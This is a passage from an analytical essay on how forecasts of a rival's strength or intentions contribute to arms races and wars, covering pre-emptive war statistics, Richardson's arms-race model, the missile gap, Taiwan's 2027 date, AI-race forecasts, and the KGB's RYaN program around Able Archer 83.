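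Van Evera, in RAND's summary, thinks there have been more pre-emptive wars than Reiter does. Lindley (2006), in *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars*, used the list of 79 wars and a database recording whether each state wanted to change the status quo. He classed a war as pre-emptive or preventive when a state content with the status quo attacked one that was not. By this rule, between 19 and 33 percent of the wars qualify, or about 15 to 26, and his best estimate is 29 percent. The attackers in these wars had on average less than half the power of their targets, which he takes as a sign of desperation. The share rose from at most 18 percent in the nineteenth century to at least 30 percent after 1945.

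Lindley's figures are compatible with Reiter's. Lindley's databases do not record how soon an attacker expected to be attacked, so he cannot separate pre-emptive wars from preventive ones, and nearly all of his cases could be preventive. His rule can also miss pre-emption, since a state that wants more territory may still attack out of fear. Together, the two counts suggest that governments quite often go to war over forecasts about the distant future, but seldom over forecasts of an imminent attack.

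Both counts leave out most of the ways a forecast can help cause a war. Reiter looks at the motive for the first attack, but in 1967 the false Soviet report influenced Egypt, which did not attack first. If Israel had attacked only to reopen the strait, Reiter would not count the war, even though the report would have contributed just as much to it. He would also exclude a war like the one over Iran if its main cause was a wish to destroy missiles, even if a forecast of retaliation determined its date.

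First-strike advantages can also help cause wars that are not usually called pre-emptive. Game Theory 101's *Preemptive War* explains this through the range of settlements that both sides would prefer to fighting. Suppose two evenly matched states are quarreling over territory worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 10. Each can expect 40 from fighting, so both would prefer any division that gives each at least 40. If striking first would add 8 to a state's expected share, each can expect 48 from attacking, and only divisions between 48–52 and 52–48 prevent war. If the advantage is more than 10, no division prevents war. This is true pre-emption, and it is rare because first-strike advantages are seldom that large. But with an advantage of 8, a small disagreement about who is stronger, or a border that is awkward to move, is enough to start a war, and a historian would blame the disagreement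 rather than the first-strike advantage.

We also cannot tell from a count of wars how dangerous it is to act on a warning. We would need to know how often a government expected an attack and mobilized, and how often the rival then attacked, backed down, or had never planned to attack. Reiter's list includes only crises that ended in war. If leaders usually manage such crises well, as he believes, there may be many more that ended peacefully, and the risk in each could be low. His explanation also depends on leaders having enough time to recognize the danger and talk. They had more than a week in 1914 and three weeks in 1967, which was not enough to prevent war.

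Van Evera's last objection is that even if pre-emptive wars are few, those that have happened were devastating and more could happen. World War I, one of the three that Reiter counts, killed around nine million soldiers.

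## Do forecasts of a rival's future strength bring on arms races and preventive attacks?

Lindley's count of wars suggested that governments fight more often because a rival may become stronger than because it is about to attack. A forecast of future strength also gives a government time to build up its own arms instead of waiting or attacking. If state A expects B to have 500 missiles in five years, A can build 500 of its own, and B's forecasters then have to guess what A's missiles are for.

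### Richardson's equations

The British physicist Lewis Fry Richardson served in an ambulance unit in the First World War and tried to describe the causes of war mathematically. In his model of an arms race, *x* and *y* are the armaments of two countries, and each changes over time as follows:

d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − α*x* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *lx* − β*y* + *h*

The coefficients *k* and *l* measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms, α and β measure how much the cost of its own arms restrains it, and *g* and *h* stand for its grievances against the other. *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, a set of lecture notes from Florida State University, explains that the two countries' arms settle at a steady level if αβ is greater than *kl*. If αβ is smaller, they do not settle, and even two contented countries can race if they start with enough arms. Richardson suspected that much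 of what people blame on aggressive intentions is defensiveness.

His equations assume that each country knows what arms the other has. *A mathematical model of arm races* (2025) tracks estimated strength separately from true strength, and a simple version of that idea can show the effect of an error. Suppose α and β are 1 and both grievances are 10. A reacts to a forecast of B's arms that is always 20 percent too high, while B sees A's arms correctly.

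| Reaction (*k* and *l*) | Both see correctly | A overestimates B by 20 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | A 20, B 20 | A 22.9, B 21.4 |
| 0.9 | A 100, B 100 | A 743, B 679 |

The overestimate has the same effect as raising A's reaction by a fifth. With the weaker reaction, the product *kl* rises from 0.25 to 0.3, which changes little. With the stronger one, it rises from 0.81 to 0.97, just short of 1, the point at which the race never settles. An overestimate of 24 percent would push *kl* past 1, but the race would still be slow. If α is 1 per year, the two countries would have reached only about 188 and 172 after ten years.

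The table also assumes that A's analysts never notice their mistake. If they instead make it only once, forecasting that B will have 24 when it would have had 20, then with the weaker reaction A arms to 22 and B responds by arming to 21, so a quarter of the error comes true. With the stronger reaction and a forecast of 120 instead of 100, A arms to 118 and B to about 116, so 81 percent of the error comes true. The share that comes true is *kl* divided by αβ, the same ratio that determines whether the race is stable. The whole error comes true only when that ratio reaches 1, and above 1 B arms beyond the mistaken forecast.

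Analysts who learn from what they see will eventually get back to 20 or 100. But with the stronger reaction, they will see B at 116 after forecasting 120, and could understandably think they had been nearly right.

It is much less certain that real states behave like this. Richardson tested his equations on the combined defense budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary, which rose from £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913. He plotted each year's increase against the total and got an almost straight line, with a slope that put the four countries well into the unstable range. He called the fit marvelous, but it had only four points. Smith (2020) points out in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* that budgets could grow in the same way if each country's own arms industry and military were pushing them up, or if both sides were reacting to a third country. Statisticians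 have found limited evidence of stable reactions of Richardson's kind. India and Pakistan seemed to fit from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern broke down at about the time both acquired nuclear weapons.

Richardson said his equations showed "what people would do if they did not stop to think". They don't include a decision to use force, so a solution that grows without limit means unlimited spending, not necessarily war. He found that historians mentioned an arms race before only 10 of the 84 wars from 1820 to 1929.

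### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced the successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched the first satellite, Sputnik. Late that year the CIA forecast that the Soviets would have 100 ICBMs by 1960, and the US Air Force forecast 500, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*. The Soviets had two at the end of 1960. The predicted Soviet lead became known as the missile gap.

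Later forecasts were not much better. *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter 1975), a CIA history, compares the number of Soviet launchers that US intelligence agencies forecast in February 1960 with the number the Soviets actually had.

| Date | Actual | Agencies' joint forecast | Air Force forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

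The Soviets kept testing their first ICBM, so the analysts behind these numbers reasonably assumed that Moscow would deploy it widely. But Soviet leaders had decided to build only a few and wait for a better missile, because the first one was cumbersome and could not hold its fuel for long. The CIA's specialists were puzzled at the time. Judging by the American program, a deployment on the forecast scale would have needed up to 500,000 construction workers, yet they could not confirm a single operational site outside the test range. Air Force intelligence concluded that the United States was failing to see the sites.

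Khrushchev encouraged the Americans to overestimate Soviet missile strength. In February 1959 he announced that his country was mass-producing ICBMs, and CIA analysts accepted the claim as fact that June. When his son asked why he exaggerated, Khrushchev replied that the number of missiles mattered less than the Americans' belief in Soviet power. Some Americans also had an interest in high estimates. The Air Force stood to gain from a large Soviet threat, and John F. Kennedy used its figures against the Republicans in the 1960 presidential campaign.

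After the Soviets shot down a U-2 spy plane in May 1960, the CIA lost its best source of photographs of the country. Satellites began to replace it in August, and by the summer of 1961 their photographs were good enough to show where missile sites were and were not. Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet military intelligence officer spying for the CIA and the British, told them that the missile gap was a hoax. That September, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), a secret estimate that the State Department has since published, lowered the estimate of the current Soviet force to between 10 and 25 launchers. It forecast 75 to 125 by mid-1963, which proved right this time. The Air Force dissented again and expected about 250.

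By then the United States was already building faster. Kennedy ordered the Navy to speed up its Polaris submarines ten days after taking office, and in March 1961 he raised the goal to 29 boats carrying 464 missiles. Shapley (2013), in *Promise and Power*, explains that officials wanted to close the missile gap and to deter a surprise attack on American bombers, which were easy to destroy on the ground. Their fear for the bombers did not depend entirely on the inflated forecast. Officials had also begun to back away from the claim of a missile gap in February, before Kennedy's second order, and the country went on to build more than 1,000 ICBMs after it knew how few the Soviets had. The exaggerated forecast probably sped up the American build-up but cannot explain all of it.

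The case that the American build-up then drove the Soviet one starts with the Soviet position by late 1961. The United States was publicly announcing its superiority, and Soviet leaders knew that the Americans could now both count and locate the few, unprotected Soviet missiles. According to an unsigned article on the website Weapons and Warfare, Carl Kaysen, an aide to Kennedy, asked whether an American force sized to an exaggerated estimate might spur the Soviets to build more.

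The missiles that Khrushchev sent to Cuba in 1962 fit this account. The September 1961 estimate was that the Soviets had 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, which could reach Europe from Soviet territory but not the United States. Missiles of that kind could reach American cities from Cuba, so moving some there was a quick way to narrow the real missile gap, which favored the United States. By around 1967 the Soviets had more ICBMs than the Americans had forecast for 1963, and by the early 1970s they had more than the United States.

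But the Soviets may have wanted a large force anyway. According to the American estimate, their leaders had always wanted several hundred launchers, and Penkovskiy warned in 1961 that the country would eventually have many missiles because millions of people were working toward it. Khrushchev said he had sent missiles to Cuba to protect it from an American invasion. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Decade of Détente* (2013) attributes the later build-up to the Soviets' determination never to be humiliated again as they were in Cuba. If the American lead was one reason for sending the missiles, however, that humiliation was partly an indirect result of the missile gap.

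The National Institute for Public Policy's *The "Action Reaction" Arms Race Narrative* (2021) rejects the idea that American restraint would have ended the arms race, and complains that the idea's supporters rarely examine the history carefully. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) is defensive but plausible on the crisis. Its draft talking points concede that the estimates contributed to the crisis but blame Soviet advances in missiles and space for causing it.

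### When forecasters guess too low

Critics of American nuclear policy often generalized from the missile gap, arguing that the United States invariably overestimated Soviet forces, built too much in response, and forced the Soviets to follow. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter tested the first part of this claim in *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974). He compared 51 predictions of Soviet missile and bomber numbers, taken from the US defense secretary's annual statements between 1962 and 1972, with what the Soviets had deployed by the predicted dates. He found that the United States had systematically guessed too low, over a period much longer than the roughly three-year missile gap. Even during the gap, he argued, it had underestimated Soviet missiles aimed at Europe by about as much as it had overestimated ICBMs.

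Wohlstetter also questioned whether an overestimate always produces a build-up. Robert McNamara, defense secretary under Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson, argued in 1967 that a large missile defense system was not worth building because the Soviets could cheaply add enough missiles to defeat it. A large enough threat can make a response look futile, and a low estimate can tempt a government into an ambitious program it would have abandoned had it known the truth. In Richardson's terms, *k* may vary and even turn negative.

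Budgets also limit arms races. A 1958 study assumed that the Soviets would need at least 50,000 missiles to destroy 4,000 Western launchers, and that the West might then build half a million missiles to destroy the Soviet ones. Wohlstetter noted that half a million missiles would have cost more than the US national product, and that American spending on strategic forces had fallen since 1961.

These findings count against the theory that exaggerated fear drove the whole race, but they don't rule out a different kind of feedback. Wohlstetter tested predictions made while the United States was rapidly enlarging its own force. If the Soviets were reacting to that, forecasters who ignored the reaction would have guessed too low, as they did. They would also have guessed too low if they had underestimated an independent Soviet plan. To tell these explanations apart, we would need to know how many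 missiles Soviet planners wanted before they saw the American build-up.

### Fighting now because of later

A forecast of a rival's growth can also lead to a preventive attack. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon explained why a shift in power can cause a war that both sides want to avoid. The state that is growing stronger cannot make a binding promise not to use its strength later, which Fearon called a commitment problem.

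Suppose two states, A and B, are dividing a territory worth 100 a year for five years. A war would settle who owns it for the whole period and cost each of them 10. A would have a 0.7 probability of winning a war today, so it can expect 340 from fighting and B can expect 140. Both would prefer a treaty that gives A 70 a year and B 30.

But A's analysts forecast that its chance of winning will drop to 0.3 after the first year. B could then expect 270 from fighting over the remaining 400, so it would have no reason to keep accepting 30 a year. B may sincerely intend to keep the treaty, but A cannot enforce it. The most A can hope for from peace is 230, made up of 100 from holding the whole territory in the first year and 130 after that. Attacking now is worth 340.

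If the analysts had forecast a drop to only 0.6, peace could have given A as much as 350, and B could have prevented the war by offering generous terms in the first year. The two forecasts differ only in how fast they expect B to grow, which is the kind of estimate the missile gap analysts got wrong.

If A wins a preventive war against B, B never grows strong, and nobody learns whether it would have without the attack. By attacking, A has kept its forecast of B's strength from coming true and fulfilled its other belief, that war with B was coming sooner or later.

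Before the First World War, Germany's leaders expected Russia's army to become much stronger within a few years. In the summer of 1914, Russia adopted an armament program that was due to add nearly half a million men to its peacetime army by about 1917, and French loans were paying for railroads that would carry them west faster. Gottlieb von Jagow, the German foreign secretary, later recalled that Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, had told him in the spring of 1914 that Russia would finish arming in two or three years. According to Jagow, Moltke did not know how Germany would cope after that and saw no alternative to a preventive war while Germany could still win.

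Germany helped bring on the Russian military expansion it feared. The expansion was partly a response to Germany's defense budget, which rose 40 percent in 1913, from £68 million to £95 million by Richardson's figures. Some German leaders then gave the forecast of Russian strength in 1917 as one reason for taking risks in July 1914, though the mobilizations may also have helped cause the war. Copeland considers the forecast the main reason. This view doesn't easily explain why Germany passed up a much better chance for war in 1905, when Russia had just lost to Japan. Russia's collapse in 1917 doesn't show whether the forecast was right, because three years of war caused the collapse.

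### The year 2027

The best-known forecast of this kind today concerns a Chinese attack on Taiwan. In March 2021 Admiral Philip Davidson, then head of the US Indo-Pacific Command, told a Senate committee that the threat to Taiwan would become manifest within six years. That meant by 2027, the centenary of China's army and a date the Communist Party had already set for modernizing it. In 2023 the CIA's director, William Burns, said that Xi Jinping had ordered the army to be ready to invade by 2027, but that this did not mean Xi had decided to invade.

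The Pentagon's December 2025 report on China's military said that Beijing expects to be able to win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027. US intelligence agencies judged in their March 2026 annual threat assessment that Chinese leaders do not plan to invade in 2027 and have no fixed timetable for unification. These findings are compatible because the first concerns China's capabilities and the second its intentions. Americans argued over the same distinction in January 1960, when Defense Secretary Thomas Gates told Congress that estimates of Soviet missiles would now show what the Soviets would probably build rather than what they could build.

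Public debate tends to ignore the distinction. Taiwan's president, Lai Ching-te, cited 2027 in November 2025 when he proposed about $40 billion in extra defense spending. Beijing accuses Washington of inflating the threat to justify arms sales. According to American officials, Xi told President Joe Biden in 2023 that he had heard the reports about 2027 and that there was no such plan.

The 2027 date could make an invasion less likely or more likely. If it leads Taiwan to buy mines, mobile missiles and shelters, an invasion becomes less attractive, and the forecast is less likely to come true. But weapons take years to arrive. If Chinese leaders came to think Taiwan would be much harder to take in 2030 than in 2027, they would face the same choice as A in the example above. No public evidence shows that they reason this way. If 2027 passes without an attack, some will credit deterrence and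 others will say there was never a plan. American intelligence agencies already lean toward the second explanation.

### Forecasts about advanced AI

Some forecasters expect a larger and faster shift in power from artificial intelligence. They argue that if AI systems began to improve themselves quickly, the country in the lead could gain a decisive military advantage. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the United States to race for that lead, and later that year a congressional commission recommended an AI program modeled on the Manhattan Project.

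Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that China is racing to build superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and China's public statements and behavior do not obviously suggest that it is trying to get there first. They cite the AI policy researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who argues that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence comes almost entirely from people associated with the United States. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which, like the Air Force in 1960, know more than outsiders do and benefit if the government believes in the threat. If the story is wrong, an American crash program might make it true by persuading China to start its own.

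A proposal from Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, shows how forecasts could bring on an arms race without anyone exaggerating on purpose. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) think it reasonable to assume that other countries are looking for ways around American military superiority. They warn that the lack of public evidence of AI breakthroughs should not reassure anyone, because a country that made one would hide it. The Air Force explained the missing missile sites in much the same way. Generous, Cook and Pruet also argue that the United States can learn what thousands of AI agents might discover about its weaknesses only by trying it on a large scale. That would mean building much of the capability in order to forecast it. They suggest preparing a wide range of new weapons too, and acknowledge that this could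 invite a destabilizing arms race.

Fearon's argument explains why such forecasts might also lead to attacks. If the leader in AI could soon dictate terms, its rivals would have little reason to trust any promise it made today. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose that states deter one another from seeking such dominance by threatening to sabotage any project that comes close, first with cyberattacks and, if those fail, with strikes on data centers. Rendall and colleagues think that a government might risk nuclear war to stop a rival, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, especially if it could see that the rival's AI was improving itself rapidly. They add that Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, so an AI race would make a crisis there more dangerous.

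They also give reasons for doubt. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, although that attitude could change quickly. Sabotage might not work, and it is hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless. Fearon himself doubts that even a superintelligent system could overcome the countermeasures that protect nuclear forces. The earlier arithmetic supports the point about nuclear war. If each side lost 300 by fighting instead of 10, A could expect only 50 from attacking, and a single year of peace on good terms would be worth more. A cyberattack would bring much smaller losses, so sabotage seems a more likely response to these forecasts than war.

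A mistaken forecast about AI may also last longer than the missile gap did. Satellite photographs corrected the American estimates within about a year because missile launchers are large and easy to count. Photographs can show a data center but not how capable its AI systems are. Existing tests of AI capabilities are imprecise even for the people who can run them.

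## What happened when the Soviet Union used a computer to watch for nuclear attack?

In the 1980s the KGB, the Soviet intelligence and security service, ran a warning program called RYaN, after the Russian initials for "nuclear missile attack". A computer model scored Soviet strength relative to America's, while officers abroad looked for signs that Western governments were preparing to strike. RYaN is the closest historical match to a modern state forecasting system, and some writers think it helped bring the superpowers close to nuclear war in November 1983.

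### A score out of 100

Most of what outsiders know about the model comes from *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret report by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. Board members read hundreds of documents and conducted more than 75 interviews. The government declassified the report in 2015 but blacked out many passages, often including the sources.

According to the Board, the KGB told the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, that it could not assess the balance between the superpowers without a computer model. The model began running in 1979. It held about 40,000 weighted elements, which reportedly covered the military, political and economic factors that Soviet experts thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and state planners supplied figures on the budget, labor, natural resources and currency reserves. From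 all this, the program calculated a single score for Soviet strength, with American strength fixed at 100.

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 70 | A desirable margin of safety |
| 60 | Safe against an American first strike |
| 45 | The score by 1984 |
| 40 | The critical threshold |

Some in the KGB had hoped that new technology would raise the score, but the score fell. If it dropped below 40, the KGB and the military would tell the political leaders that they could no longer guarantee the country's security. The report also contains a claim that the Soviet Union would launch a pre-emptive attack within a few weeks of the score falling that low, but censors blacked out the source, so outsiders cannot judge its reliability. The Board found no sign that the model was part of any military plan, or that the Politburo had made contingency plans based on its scores. It could not tell how much the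 monthly results influenced the Politburo, but it suspected that the leaders, nearly all of whom had trained as engineers, would find a number persuasive.

KGB analysts assumed that the United States might launch a surprise attack if it became much stronger than the Soviet Union. The model did not forecast American decisions, and nothing in its database could disprove this. There was some evidence against the assumption, since the United States did not attack in 1961, when its lead was far greater than in 1984. A Soviet strike at a score of 39 would have been closer to a preventive attack than a pre-emptive one, because the score measured Soviet weakness, not signs of a coming attack.

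Because American strength was always set at 100, an American build-up would lower the Soviet score even if the Soviet Union lost nothing. Soviet deployments could therefore lower it by provoking a Western reply. In late 1983 NATO began to deploy Pershing II and cruise missiles in Europe to counter Soviet SS-20 missiles. The Soviets calculated that the Pershings would cut their warning of an attack on Moscow to about eight minutes. They put the missile's range at 2,500 kilometers, but its actual range was 1,800, too short to reach Moscow from West Germany.

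### Parking lots and blood drives

In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, then chairman of the KGB, told a conference of its officers that the new Reagan administration was actively preparing for war and might strike first. He made strategic military intelligence the KGB's top priority. In February 1983 the KGB sent its London office a list of seven immediate tasks and thirteen longer-term ones, including checking how much blood the blood banks held. Officers had to report every two weeks, even if they had nothing new.

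The Stasi, East Germany's security service, kept a copy of the KGB's catalog, *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* (1984). Some of its entries are signs any warning staff would watch for, such as nuclear weapons leaving storage or missile submarines hurrying out to sea. Others include a crowded White House parking lot, officials leaving dinners early, the mass slaughter of livestock and the closing of large museums.

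*Forecasting Nuclear War*, a set of essays by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer that accompanies the Stasi's files on RYaN, counts 292 indicators. Jones thinks the full catalog makes the program look more rational than the previously known extracts did. For example, RYaN's watchers had found the two aircraft from which an American president would command a nuclear war.

The best evidence of how the reporting worked comes from London, where Oleg Gordievsky, a senior KGB officer, was secretly working for the British. None of the officers there who handled RYaN believed an attack was close, but they sent in whatever matched the list. In March 1984 the office sent Moscow a top-priority cable, marked "of strategic importance", about a cruise missile exercise at Greenham Common, a base in England. It had taken the story from a British newspaper. A junior officer sent another urgent message after listening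 to the BBC. When the office reported a local campaign for blood donors, headquarters praised the report as especially interesting.

KGB reports did not normally give specific sources, so analysts in Moscow could easily miss that a warning had come from a newspaper. The reports increased the alarm at headquarters, which then demanded more reports. Gordievsky called this "a vicious circle of intelligence collection and assessment". His testimony is central to this account, but Jones notes that KGB annual reports and Czechoslovak and Bulgarian files broadly support it.

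The catalog could also have led Moscow to mistake Western reactions to Soviet spying for preparations for war. Its indicators included closer surveillance of Soviet officials, expulsions, visa refusals, tighter security at government buildings and public statements about Soviet aggression. Western governments did all of these things in response to Soviet spying. If counterintelligence services noticed KGB officers counting cars outside ministries, they would watch them more closely, and Moscow could then record the surveillance as a sign of coming war. No published document shows this happening. The FBI did notice that Soviet spies were trying harder to obtain US military plans from 1982, but the Advisory Board found that this information never reached the analysts who were studying Soviet fears.

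### Able Archer 83

In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer, its annual exercise in the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. Relations with the Soviet Union were already very bad. In September Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner, and later that month a Soviet early-warning system had reported American missiles that did not exist (The Conversation, *How the world reached the brink of nuclear war*). That report was a false detection, not a forecast. In the exercise's scenario, a war began in Yemen and spread until Yugoslavia, Finland and Norway fell to a Soviet offensive (Miles 2021, *The Mythical War Scare of 1983*).

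The 1983 exercise differed from earlier ones. NATO tried out new procedures for releasing weapons, and its messages took the forces on paper from normal readiness through each stage of alert, where earlier scenarios had kept them at general alert throughout. Some American aircraft crews practiced taxiing out of their hangars with realistic dummy warheads. The Board describes these Soviet reactions:

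- From 4 to 10 November the air force suspended all flights except intelligence missions, probably to have as many aircraft as possible ready for combat.
- Helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage sites to the units that would use them.
- Some units went on 30-minute readiness around the clock and received priority targets.
- The Soviets flew more than 36 intelligence flights, significantly more than during previous Able Archers.
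- On 8 or 9 November Moscow told KGB offices in Western Europe to report on the increased alert at American bases. According to Gordievsky, there was no such alert.

The Board dates the exercise to 7–11 November. Unredacted's *War Scare* (2017) reprints a letter that uses a US Air Force report to correct an earlier claim that the exercise began on 2 November. If it began on 7 November, the Soviets grounded their aircraft three days before it started, so they were preparing for an event they expected, not reacting to anything NATO did during it.

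American intelligence saw that some Soviet air units were more ready than usual, but it learned the full extent of the alert only two weeks after the exercise ended. The grounding of aircraft did not look strange at first because it coincided with the holiday for the Bolshevik Revolution. Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, advised against raising American readiness. The Conversation's article credits him with ignoring warnings of a high nuclear alert and perhaps preventing a war. The Board, to which Perroots had written in 1989, called it "a fortuitous, if ill-informed, decision". The Board's version is more convincing, since Perroots could not have known the extent of the alert before his colleagues had worked it out.

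If he had advised the opposite, American bases might have gone on alert, and the KGB's mistaken telegram would have come true. Officers in Western Europe would have had real indicators to report, and Soviet commanders would have seen NATO preparing its forces during an exercise they feared might hide an attack. This is close to Schelling's reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

### How frightened was Moscow?

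In May and August 1984, US intelligence agencies concluded that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of imminent war and that their talk of it was propaganda. The Board disagreed. It thought key leaders had believed the United States might launch a surprise attack, perhaps under cover of an exercise, and that the alert during Able Archer could have become extremely dangerous.

Some of the best evidence that the Soviets really feared an attack is how much they spent on precautions. They cut the launch times of missile submarines on duty from hours to about 20 minutes, stopped lending army trucks for the harvest, and moved at least one factory from tractors back to tanks. William Casey, the CIA director, made this point about cost to President Reagan in June 1984, and Reagan called the events "really scary". Propaganda alone would have been cheaper. But the Soviets could also have taken these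 measures as part of a long-term plan to modernize their armed forces, which is how the agencies explained many of them.

The Board also argued that the agencies had asked too narrow a question. Even if the Soviet fear was probably an act, they should have considered the consequences of being wrong. Treating the leaders as frightened when they were calm would have done little harm, but dismissing real fear could lead the United States to hold a provocative exercise at the worst moment. Deciding when to reassure, like the earlier calculation about when to strike, depends on comparing the harm from each possible mistake.

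Miles (2020), in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, presents the main challenge to the Board's account, arguing that the Soviet Union and its allies observed the exercise calmly and that RYaN was "nowhere near operational" at the time. Torigian (2021) begins *Article Review 1024*, a review of Miles's article, by listing other famous Cold War stories that are probably false, such as Khrushchev banging his shoe on a table at the United Nations.

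The Stasi's files support Miles's account of RYaN. *About the Talks with Comrade V. A. Kryuchkov* (1983) records the head of KGB foreign intelligence telling the East Germans that work on the problem was continuing and that there were no central decisions yet. The record is dated 7 November, the day Able Archer began. Nine months later, Markus Wolf, the head of East Germany's foreign intelligence, wrote in *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem* (Wolf, 1984) that the KGB had only just set up a division to run the program. Wolf's own service did not begin collecting for RYaN in earnest until 1985.

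Benjamin Fischer, a retired CIA officer, was for years a leading believer in the war scare. After reading the Stasi files, he admitted that the stark tone of Gordievsky's cables had "mesmerized" him and most other commentators. The files include a private conversation from 1981 in which Andropov said that the Americans wanted enough superiority to declare "checkmate" without starting a war, and added that he might be mistaken. Fischer also quotes the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, who told the Politburo in May 1983 that the United States would not dare to use nuclear missiles without enough reason. Fischer now thinks the Soviets were "nervous but not to the point of shaking in their boots". He still believes they were afraid, but thinks they faced no real threat.

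The documents show that the KGB ran the program and that it expanded after 1983. They also show what the program looked for. It is still unclear what Soviet leaders believed during Able Archer. No RYaN report from that month is available, and nobody has published the telegram of 8 or 9 November. The sources for the model's scores are still secret. The Board called its account a plausible interpretation of incomplete evidence.

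Miles may be right about RYaN even if the Board is right about the alert. Soviet air units could have become alarmed without the KGB, because Warsaw Pact exercises had long portrayed a NATO surprise attack that began from a large training maneuver. In 1984 a KGB general, Lev Shapkin, told Wolf that RYaN was meant to detect a political decision to attack, and that military intelligence was responsible for watching the readiness of Western forces. No published document shows that a RYaN report or a computer score led to any of the military steps of November 1983.

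### What was wrong with the system

The catalog did not record how often each indicator appears in ordinary times. Suppose the chance that an attack is being prepared in a given month is 1 in 10,000, and that an indicator appears 90 percent of the time when an attack is being prepared and 10 percent of the time when it is not. Seeing the indicator raises the chance to about 9 in 10,000. Five such indicators would raise it to about 86 percent if they were independent. But if a single NATO exercise sets off all five, they provide no more evidence than one, and the chance is still about 9 in 10,000.

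Able Archer and the larger maneuvers around it in the autumn of 1983 would have set off many indicators at once. They involved large airlifts of American troops to Europe, the issue of protective gear, and changes in NATO communications, all of which the catalog listed. Fischer found no sign that the KGB or the Stasi had ranked the indicators or given them numerical weights, as the KGB had done with the elements of its model. He also found no set number of indicators that would count as a prediction of attack.

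Some entries ruled out innocent explanations in advance. The KGB told its officers to look for troops held in training areas "under the pretext" of exercises, and for museums that closed, perhaps under the pretext of repairs. Both services knew NATO had designed its crisis procedures to warn of a Soviet attack, but they decided that NATO could also use them to launch its own. Under these rules, almost anything NATO did could count as evidence of a planned attack.

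A few entries were more careful, such as one that counted unusual activity at NATO headquarters only if it was not part of a large command exercise. The program may also have improved with time. According to Jones, a report on Able Archer in 1987 noted that NATO had "simulated" the move from peace to war.

The absence of indicators could not reassure Moscow either. Shapkin told Wolf that about a third of American nuclear forces were always on high alert, so a decision to attack would not necessarily trigger every indicator. He wanted to keep only the indicators that an attacker could not avoid triggering. The existing list was better suited to the Second World War, when countries needed weeks to call up troops and store food. A government planning to launch missiles within the hour would gain little from slaughtering cattle, one of the listed indicators, and would have good reason to avoid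 it if it wanted surprise.

Officers also learned that Moscow valued alarming news. The order to report every two weeks, even with nothing new, was sensible because it would have shown headquarters how often each indicator appeared in peacetime. Officers in London often failed to send these reports, and headquarters sent reminders. But headquarters praised reports like the one about blood donors, and called Czechoslovak reports on the US Federal Emergency Management Agency "priceless".

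The KGB knew about some of these problems. Shapkin warned the East Germans that the large number of indicators could mislead them. According to Wolf's note, the new division would have to assess constantly whether events really amounted to a crisis. Shapkin also warned that computer projects could fail if planners did not first solve the problems of logic, software and compatibility. It is unclear from the files whether the KGB ever managed to process the indicators by computer as planned.

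### Why no attack followed

As far as anyone knows, the score never fell below 40. Even if it had, the leaders would have had to decide for themselves how to respond, since no plan linked the model's score to a missile launch. Nobody can say what they would have done, but Andropov's and Gromyko's private remarks suggest that they would not have treated a low score as an order to fire.

Soviet leaders also had very little to gain by striking first. US intelligence simulations that approximated the KGB's model suggested that only a fraction of Soviet strategic nuclear forces would survive an American surprise attack. The Board believed that the KGB's model would have shown the surviving forces delivering about 1,500 warheads, only a quarter of the 6,100 that the Soviets needed to achieve their wartime objectives. Soviet leaders could expect some American forces to survive a Soviet first strike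 too. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, the chief of the general staff and one of the most outspoken Soviet leaders about the American threat, wrote in September 1983 that "only suicides" would gamble on a first nuclear strike. By the earlier arithmetic, someone who believed that would strike first only if nearly certain that an attack was coming.

The Soviets limited their preparations and ordered many of them in secret. The Board thought they were either preparing a surprise attack of their own or trying to be ready to retaliate without provoking the attack they feared. The alert and the exercise had both ended by 11 November, which fits the second explanation better. Podvig (2025), in *False alarms and incidents*, finds no indication that Soviet bombers ever flew patrols with nuclear weapons on board, in this crisis or any other.

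The Soviet Union acted on its fears, but the United States did not respond, partly because it did not understand what was happening. It saw only some of the Soviet actions at the time, and those who later saw more took them for propaganda. The Board blamed American analysts for missing the danger. But a more alert intelligence service might have recommended a higher state of readiness, which could have been more dangerous than failing to notice.

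The predicted attack did not come. According to the Board, this and the lack of concrete evidence from abroad probably led the Politburo to reconsider in late 1984. Ogarkov lost his post that year, and Defense Minister Dmitry Ustinov died in December. In January 1985, the acting head of the London office tried to discuss RYaN with a senior friend at headquarters, who answered with "a strong Russian expletive". Mikhail Gorbachev took power that March.

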